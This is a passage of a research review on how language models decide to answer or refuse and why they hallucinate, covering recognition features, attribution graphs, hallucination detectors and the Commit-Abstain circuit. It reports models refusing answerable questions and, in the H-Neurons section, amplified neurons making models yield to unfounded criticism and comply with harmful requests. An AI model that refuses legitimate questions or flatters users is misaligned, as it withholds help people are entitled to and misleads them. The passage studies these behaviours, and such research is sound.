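None of the steering experiments on Haiku included this control. The Michael Batkin prompt required a one-word answer, so choosing the first word was the same as choosing to answer. For a longer reply, such as the refusal that eventually replaced the false answer about a paper by Karpathy, it would help to know how often Haiku refuses when someone simply makes it begin with an apology.

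### How many errors the misfire claim could cover

Nobody has measured what share of a chat model's hallucinations wrongful suppression causes, but several studies provide clues.

A rough calculation suggests that false recognition could account for only a small share of Gemma 2 2B's answers about unknown entities. The known-entity feature was active on 6% of the new songs, and in Che and Li's experiment the chat model answered 67% of the questions about unknown entities. If the two sets of names were comparable, and every activation of the feature led to an answer, false recognition would account for at most 6 of every 67 answers, or 9%. The true figure could be much higher, because one feature probably captures only part of what the model recognises. But the gap is large enough to suggest that this model often answers without recognising the name. Galeone and colleagues' experiments on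 invented entities also suggest this.

False facts about well-known entities raise a different problem, because they can come from the same associations that produce correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, which is the right answer when the question is where he studied. To find such errors, they blocked attention from the name to later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. Otherwise they called it unassociated, as when a model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of a Brenda Johnston it has no information about.

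On 12,293 prompts, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. The figure for Mistral 7B was 14%. These are probably underestimates, because the threshold is an average and many correct answers must fall below it too. The share also depends heavily on the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Among the most popular third of subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, which puts the associated share of errors at 29%. Among the least popular, it was about 1%.

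Associated hallucinations closely resembled correct recall inside the model. Corrupting the activations at the name or at the end of the prompt changed both kinds of answer in similar ways. Probes separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 in Llama, but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones.

The model recognises Obama when it makes these errors, just as it does before answering correctly about him, but its recall fails. Attributing the errors to wrongful suppression would therefore be misleading. A stronger refusal signal for familiar names would stop some of the false answers, but only by stopping many true ones as well. The Karpathy error may be of this kind.

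Training a model to refuse makes associated errors a larger share of the errors that remain. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse, using examples of unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new cases of that kind but only 28% of the associated ones (and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly). Applied to the counts above, these rates would leave about 1,329 unassociated and 1,012 associated errors, raising the associated share from 16% to 43%. This is only an illustration, but chat models have had broadly similar training, so the errors their users see may well include a larger share of associated ones than the raw counts suggest.

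Sometimes the right answer is present inside the model, but the model gives another. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from PopQA. They used three methods to decode the correct answer's first token from the middle layers, and counted the answer as readable if it scored higher than other answers to the same type of question. The correct answer was readable in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and method, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. It was readable by all three methods in only 10% to 16% of failures, so the larger figures depend a good deal on the choice of method.

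Ruscio and Thompson also found questions that a model got right with one prompt format and wrong with another. When they copied the internal state at a late layer from the successful prompt into the failing one, the model produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. In these cases, the model seems to have had the fact but failed to select it as the answer. Refusing would prevent the false answer, but a better prompt could have produced the correct one.

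Both studies had the models complete text without a chat format, so the models were unlikely to refuse. The studies identify ways a model can produce a false answer without suppressing a refusal, but they can't show how common each one is in chat.

For other errors, recognising a name hardly matters. If someone asks about the colour of a cat's feathers, the model knows what a cat is but has to notice that the premise is false. Researchers also use "hallucination" more broadly than it is used here, to include statements that contradict or add to a text in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II? (2026)* treats inventing a value that is missing from a supplied document as a separate category from gaps in factual knowledge and outdated knowledge. A summary can misreport a famous person or an obscure one, and the default-refusal account does not predict either error.

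### Neurons associated with hallucination

A single mechanism might still cause several of these errors. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for one among individual neurons in six models. The researchers collected true and false answers to TriviaQA questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that set its weights for most neurons to zero. At most 0.035% of the neurons kept a nonzero weight.

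A classifier using these neurons identified false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for equal numbers of random neurons. In five models, it was right 72% to 97% of the time on questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". In Llama 3.1 8B, it was right only 43% of the time, which was worse than with random neurons.

Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading statements in the prompt, give in to unfounded criticism and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they ask for. This explanation competes with the misfire claim, or is at least a much broader version of it. A model with a strong tendency to comply could invent an answer about Batkin even if the name did not register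 as familiar.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They could again predict false answers, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on a set of web questions. But the neurons were much less reproducible. Retraining the classifier on resampled data gave sets that shared, on average, 45% to 69% of their combined neurons. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

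The penalty helps explain this, because if two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier can keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had not selected.

The causal effects were also small. Turning off the selected neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while turning off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues emphasise that the drop is statistically significant, but it is only about one point larger than the drop from random neurons. Accuracy would not necessarily rise even if the selected neurons caused hallucinations, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a switch from inventing answers to declining would not change the score. The experiment therefore gives little support to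 the idea that these neurons produce false answers, but doesn't rule it out.

### When a dataset shortcut looks like a mechanism

A signal can predict hallucination well on one dataset even if it has nothing to do with how the model hallucinates. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in RAGTruth, a set of model answers based on supplied texts. The answers come from three tasks: answering questions, writing summaries and turning structured data into prose. People marked 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text answers as containing hallucinations, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries.

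A leading detector called ReDeEP uses attention and MLP activity to estimate whether a model relies on the supplied text or on its own memory. It reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75 on the whole set. Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with a rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and no others. This rule ignores the content of the answers, and it reached 0.71.

The arithmetic shows why. If the three tasks were equally common, data-to-text would contain 86 of every 184 hallucinations, or 47%, but only 14 of every 116 sound answers, or 12%. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of the share of hallucinations it catches and the share of sound answers it passes:

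$$\frac{0.47 + 0.88}{2} \approx 0.67.$$

A detector that reads activations can use the same shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain data in JSON format, and a probe on Llama's last layer identified them perfectly. The shortcut is useless within the data-to-text task, and there the version of ReDeEP that scored 0.73 overall scored 0.40, which is worse than chance. Probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied texts, scored close to 0.5, as did a classifier built on SAE features.

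ReDeEP's signals come from inside the model, have a plausible interpretation, and predict the labels. All three would be equally true if the signals mainly responded to JSON, but someone who looked only at the overall result could easily have explained it mechanistically.

Probes often fail on new data, but not always. Kazei trained probes to predict correct answers on one set of questions and tested them on two others. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always choosing the more common label, but in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B they lost all of it.

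The same concern applies to recognition features, because known and unknown names differ in popularity, spelling and language. Ferrando and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on new songs and by requiring each feature to work on players, films, cities and songs, which rules out cues specific to one type. They tested their predictor of wrong answers less strictly, on held-out questions from the same dataset. The contrast between Jordan and Batkin had no such safeguards. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any detector with simple rules based on the dataset and testing it on data from elsewhere. They also advise researchers to study narrower, well-defined problems, such as whether a model knows a given entity, instead of hallucination in general.

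## Repetition in other models and at other sizes

The generality claim needs evidence from models other than Claude 3.5 Haiku. People use the word "replication" for several kinds of work, which bear on the claim very differently. Researchers may use the same method to build attribution graphs for some other behaviour in another model, which tests the tools but not the explanation of hallucination. They may look for a similar mechanism with a different method, as Ferrando and colleagues did when they found recognition features in Gemma and Llama with SAEs. Or they may repeat the hallucination experiment itself, tracing how a chat model processes questions about familiar and invented people, then raising and lowering the corresponding features. Only this last kind would test the parts of the account together, and very little of it has been done.

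### Attribution graphs in open models

In the landscape report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues collected early results from groups that had rebuilt the method. The groups had written at least three separate implementations, and visitors to the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs. The main results were:

| Model | Behaviour | What the graphs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas | "Texas" features, then "say Austin" features, plus a direct path from Dallas to Austin |
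| Llama 3.2 1B | Continuing an ambiguous sentence | Features for the end of a clause and for a sentence's subject |
| GPT-2 small | Completing a range of years | Several rules of thumb that favour later years |
| Several models | Acronyms and rhymes | Features for individual letters, often a poor match for the rhyme |

The report lists hallucination among the behaviours that the original study examined in Haiku, but describes no attempt to reproduce that result. Lindsey and colleagues also concede that the behaviours and mechanisms studied in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

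Some of these repetitions are quite convincing. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for building the graphs and tests it on two of the original cases. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. The researchers then set the "Texas" features to −4 times their original values, and the California features, found on a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times theirs. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%. They also traced a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, but their aim was to find out how the model chooses a language. They write that nobody has used circuits to study refusal systematically.

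A repetition is more informative when the mechanism is already known. The interpretability company Goodfire describes such a test in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the model, built a graph for this one prompt, and measured how the most influential features behaved for about 100 starting years.

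Many of the features made sense, but they did not match the known neurons well. One promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would raise the score of 62 even after 90. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, and presumably other features cover other ranges. Lindsey and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from the way sparse transcoders are trained. So if a refusal circuit in another model looked different from Haiku's, the dictionary could be the reason.

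Size may matter as well. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, used circuit tracing to look for planning and found that it appeared as the models grew. The mechanism for refusing questions about unfamiliar people could also emerge only in larger models, so its absence from a model with two billion parameters would be weak evidence that Haiku lacks it.

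### Jordan and Batkin in Gemma 2 2B

The closest thing to a direct repetition seems to be *Entity-Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post by one person. It used per-layer transcoders and the same two names as the Haiku study. The base version of Gemma has had no chat training, so the prompts were sentences to complete, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Gemma gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan. For Michael Batkin, its top answer was "golf", at 12.1%.

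The author found 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin, and switched them on in the Batkin prompt at various multiples of their values for Jordan:

| Strength | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | golf |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course |
| 10× | 0.6% | course |

The result at double strength is too weak to prove the post's claim that entity-recognition features are sufficient to cause hallucination. Gemma was already inventing a sport for Batkin, so the intervention replaced one false answer with another. The 4,697 features also cover everything the dictionary represents about Jordan but not about Batkin, presumably including that Jordan plays basketball. Moving all of them mostly shows that one can copy a fact from one prompt to another. In the original steering experiment, Haiku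 chose a seemingly random sport, which is closer to what one would expect from a signal that only permits an answer.

A result from the post's Arabic prompts supports the same conclusion. When Gemma was asked in Arabic to complete a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, its top answer was Dubai. When the author moved the tower's features to an invented tower, the probability of Dubai rose from 2.8% to as much as 7.5%. The features evidently carried the stored answer, even though it was wrong.

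The ablation results are less favourable. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about 29, so the drop is almost no evidence about Jordan's features in particular.

A narrower test used 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names, which makes them better candidates for a general recognition signal. Removing them caused a drop of 1.8%, compared with an average of 7.0% for random features. The author concludes that the shared features are not the circuit. But the random sets contained 535 features, about five times as many. Per feature, the drop was about 0.017% for the shared features and 0.013% for the random ones, so this comparison doesn't show that the shared features matter less, and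 it gives no sign that they matter much more.

The post also reports that Batkin's prompt had 9.7 million inhibitory edges and Jordan's 6.8 million, and takes this as consistent with the Haiku study. A simpler explanation is that Batkin's prompt had more active features, 7,035 against 5,804. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features, and

$$\left(\frac{7035}{5804}\right)^2 \approx 1.47, \qquad \frac{9.7}{6.8} \approx 1.43.$$

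The extra inhibitory edges are therefore about what one would expect from the extra features alone.

None of this could have tested the default claim, because that claim is about what a chat model does when nothing suppresses its refusals. A base model rarely completes a sentence about someone's sport with a refusal, and even Haiku supplied a sport for Batkin outside the chat format. Without refusals, recognition has nothing to suppress, so a base model can't test the claims about suppression or misfires either. The author acknowledges that the study is about recognition, not refusal circuits.

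The post's results on recognition agree fairly well with earlier work. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs on the same model and found the strongest recognition features at layer 9. The post's 106 shared features were spread over all 26 layers but concentrated in layers 4 to 10, with 17 in layer 10. The two results may describe the same signal. Transcoder features represent what each layer adds, while SAEs on the residual stream represent what has accumulated, so a signal that several layers build up would be easiest to read near the end of that range. However, the post's features come from comparing three familiar names with a few others, and many of them probably separate the names by chance.

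### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examines the decision to answer or decline in many more models, but with different methods and questions. The study used ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions with no known answer, such as unsolved research problems. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue requires several steps of reasoning, and the researchers made questions unanswerable by removing a needed document.

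They measured each model's preference from its scores for the first token of the reply. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a set of 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and let $\mathcal{C}$ be all other tokens. With $z_t(x)$ as the logit of token $t$ on prompt $x$, the commit-abstain margin is

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x).$$

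A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of them. Nguyen and colleagues call these cases unsupported commitment.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin splits into one contribution from each attention head and each MLP. If $c_k(x)$ is the output of component $k$ and $u_t$ is the direction that raises the logit of token $t$, the contribution is

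$$v_k(x) = \left(u_{c^*} - u_{a^*}\right)^T c_k(x),$$

where $c^*$ and $a^*$ are the top tokens in the two sets. To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each candidate a gate, a number $G_k = \sigma(g_k)$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output ($\sigma$ is the sigmoid function). They left the model's weights alone and adjusted only the gates, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x} (2y-1)\,\Delta(x \mid G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_k \mathrm{clip}(g_k, -C, C).$$

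Here $B$ is the number of questions in a batch, $C$ is a constant that limits how far each gate's setting can count, and $y$ is 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one. The first term rewards gates that raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The researchers first trained with $\lambda = 0$. From that result, they trained twice more, once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes every gate open, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes every gate closed. They classed components that stayed open despite the pressure to close as commitment-promoting, and those that stayed closed despite the pressure to open as abstention-promoting. Components that opened in the first of these runs and closed in the second were classed as irrelevant.

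The two groups together form the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. The researchers had first selected about 80 candidate components per model, which capped the circuit's size. But in three models where they tried up to four times as many candidates, the circuit gained at most three components.

Their explanation is that models hallucinate because a commitment to answering builds up in earlier layers, and the signal to abstain arrives later and is often too weak to reverse it. In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones over the first 60% to 80% of the layers. The way the margin developed also supports this explanation. Contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network, both on correct refusals and on unsupported commitments. After that, the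 total fell sharply on correct refusals but kept rising for a while on unsupported commitments.

### What the components do

The names of the two groups are misleading. A component's label depends on whether its contribution to the margin is larger on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes towards answering or refusing. The third row below is Nguyen and colleagues' own example, and the other rows apply the same rule to invented numbers.

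| Contribution on answerable questions | On unanswerable questions | Effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | Favours answering when an answer exists | Commitment-promoting |
| 0 | −2 | Favours refusing when no answer exists | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Favours answering, mostly when no answer exists | Abstention-promoting |
| −2 | 0 | Favours refusing when an answer exists | Abstention-promoting |

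A component that does what a good refusal signal should do would therefore count as commitment-promoting. This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all test questions switched from refusal to answer, and only 3.4% switched the other way. Removing the abstention-promoting components produced more answers on average, but more refusals in four of the ten models.

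The ablations show that the commitment-promoting components carry information about whether a question is answerable. Removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for 20 random sets of the same size. The hallucination experiments on Haiku lacked a proper matched control like this one.

The evidence that the abstention signal is inherently weak is less convincing. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the outputs of components by up to 1,000. Amplifying components that promote commitment nearly eliminated wrongful refusals, but amplifying those that promote abstention did not eliminate unsupported commitments. The researchers infer that the abstention-promoting components provide only a corrective signal and can't guarantee a refusal.

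But the definition of the margin could produce this asymmetry on its own. Scaling up a model's activations 1,000 times may well make it produce an arbitrary token, and every token outside the list of 17 counts as a commitment. Phi-4-mini's results fit this explanation. Its rate of unsupported commitment fell from 35% to 14% when the researchers amplified the abstention-promoting components threefold, but returned to 35% at 100 times. In seven of the ten models, the rate at 1,000 times was within about half a percentage point of its starting value. Amplifying random components as well would help separate the two explanations, but the paper describes no such control for this test.

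The circuit is useful in practice regardless of how its parts are labeled. A small classifier trained on the components' contributions decided correctly whether to answer 81% of the time, 12 percentage points better than using the sign of the margin. It also cut wrongful refusals from 32% to 13%. A classifier trained on components outside the circuit did barely better than the margin.

The researchers repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B and tested the classifiers on two new benchmarks. The four accuracy gains ranged from 1 to 15 points and averaged 6.3. This suggests that components carrying the relevant information can also be found in larger models. The paper gives neither ablation results nor the order of the layers for these two models, so the results do not test early commitment and late correction at that size.

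### Whether refusal starts on or arrives late

The two accounts seem to contradict each other. In Haiku, refusal is supposedly on until recognition turns it off, while in the ten open models it supposedly arrives late and has to overcome a tendency to answer. A simplified version makes the difference clearer. Write the final margin as $\Delta = a - r$, where $a$ is the push towards an answer and $r$ is the push towards refusal. The accounts give different formulas for $r$:

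$$r_{\text{default}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_0 - s\,k), \qquad r_{\text{late}} = w\,u.$$

Here $k$ is how familiar the name is, $u$ is how strongly the model registers that it can't answer, and $r_0$, $s$ and $w$ are positive constants. In both accounts, the model hallucinates because the refusal signal is smaller than $a$. Familiarity has reduced the signal in the default-refusal account, whereas in the late-correction account it never became large enough.

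An experiment could distinguish the default-refusal account from the late-correction account. Removing only the recognition of Jordan's name would reduce $k$ to zero. The default-refusal account predicts that refusal would then return, while the late-correction account predicts no change, provided that the removal does not itself make the question look unanswerable. Lindsey and colleagues did similar experiments in which they lowered the "known answer" features. Their results favour a default, but they required strong interventions.

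Both results can also be true, because the studies measured different things. The Haiku study followed features inside the network, including some that affect the output only through other features. Nguyen and colleagues added up direct contributions to the logits. A refusal signal could be active from the middle layers onwards without directly raising the score of "Unfortunately", and would then appear in their totals only when a later layer used it to raise that score. The Haiku graph for Batkin also contains a push towards answering, from the features that promote names of sports.

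The questions differ too. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare familiar names with unfamiliar ones, and two of their three benchmarks give the model the text it should answer from. They explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. The Karpathy error is one of these, because Karpathy has written papers that the model could have named.

Whether a model refuses by default may also depend on the task. In the Commit-Abstain data, Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards refusing 74% of the answerable questions from MuSiQue but only 29% of those from KUQ. A single default for all chat models also looks unlikely, because Kazei found a small Qwen model that answered by default, while a small Llama model refused every question about invented entities in tests by Galeone and colleagues.

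Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, propose another rival explanation, which involves no refusal mechanism. They suggest that models hallucinate when strong associations between words override the context. In one example, a question about the technology entrepreneur Elon Ganor leads to an answer about Elon Musk, because "Elon" and "tech" are so closely associated with Musk. The paper uses "hallucination" more broadly than this report does, to include interpreting a bass at a concert as a fish.

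Their main evidence is a correlation of −0.86 between hallucination rates and the correct pathways' share of total pathway strength. This is less impressive than it sounds, because deciding which pathways are correct requires knowing the right answer, and the pathway strengths are supposed to determine the output. A low share therefore comes close to restating that the model favoured a wrong answer. The Ganor example is also compatible with the misfire claim, since part of an unfamiliar name could activate recognition features for a famous person.

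### The gap in scale

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced it. There appears to be no published hallucination circuit for any frontier model released in 2026. The closest work is a more general account in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests. It describes experimenting with attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic can therefore build such graphs for a much newer model, but a published comparison of familiar and unfamiliar names, with accompanying interventions, is still missing.

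Results from small models may not predict what such a comparison would find. *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, the activations for hallucinated and well-founded text were easiest to tell apart about halfway through the network. The separation was clearer in the larger models, but hallucination was harder to suppress by cancelling individual neurons. The three models come from different families, so size may not explain these differences. If the trend is real, a larger model might have clearer recognition features that are harder to use for reducing hallucination.

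Lack of access is the most obvious obstacle to testing this. Building an attribution graph requires a model's weights and activations, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't release, so only Anthropic can repeat the original experiment on Haiku or extend it to Haiku's successors.

Cost is another obstacle, mostly because of the dictionary. Once the transcoders exist, building a graph takes only a minute or two even for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. But because CLT features can write to their own layer and every later one, a model with $L$ layers needs

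$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

blocks of decoder vectors, compared with $L$ for per-layer transcoders. That is 78 against 12 for GPT-2 small, and would be 5,050 against 100 for a model with 100 layers. The CLT that Goodfire trained had 49,152 features per layer, and each decoder vector has 768 numbers, so its decoders contain about 2.9 billion weights. GPT-2 small itself has 124 million. The training data is also bulky. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, although researchers can avoid storing them all at once.

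Differences in refusal training make any result harder to interpret. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes asking a panel of models about people and projects that range from obscure to universally known. Some models often replied that they did not know, while others produced a confident biography for every name. A model that never declines has no visible default refusal to trace, however well it separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. If researchers failed to find Haiku's circuit in such a model, the most likely reason would be the model's training, so the failure would be weak evidence against the description of the circuit in Haiku.

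A much better repetition than the existing one is possible despite these obstacles. Hanna and colleagues have released per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and chat-trained versions of these models are openly available. A researcher could first check which people a model knows and when it declines to answer, then trace matched questions about familiar, half-familiar and invented names. Raising and lowering the recognition features, with random features as a control, would test suppression in a second chat model. Repeating this at different sizes would show whether the mechanism changes as models grow, since the models belong to one family and had much the same training.
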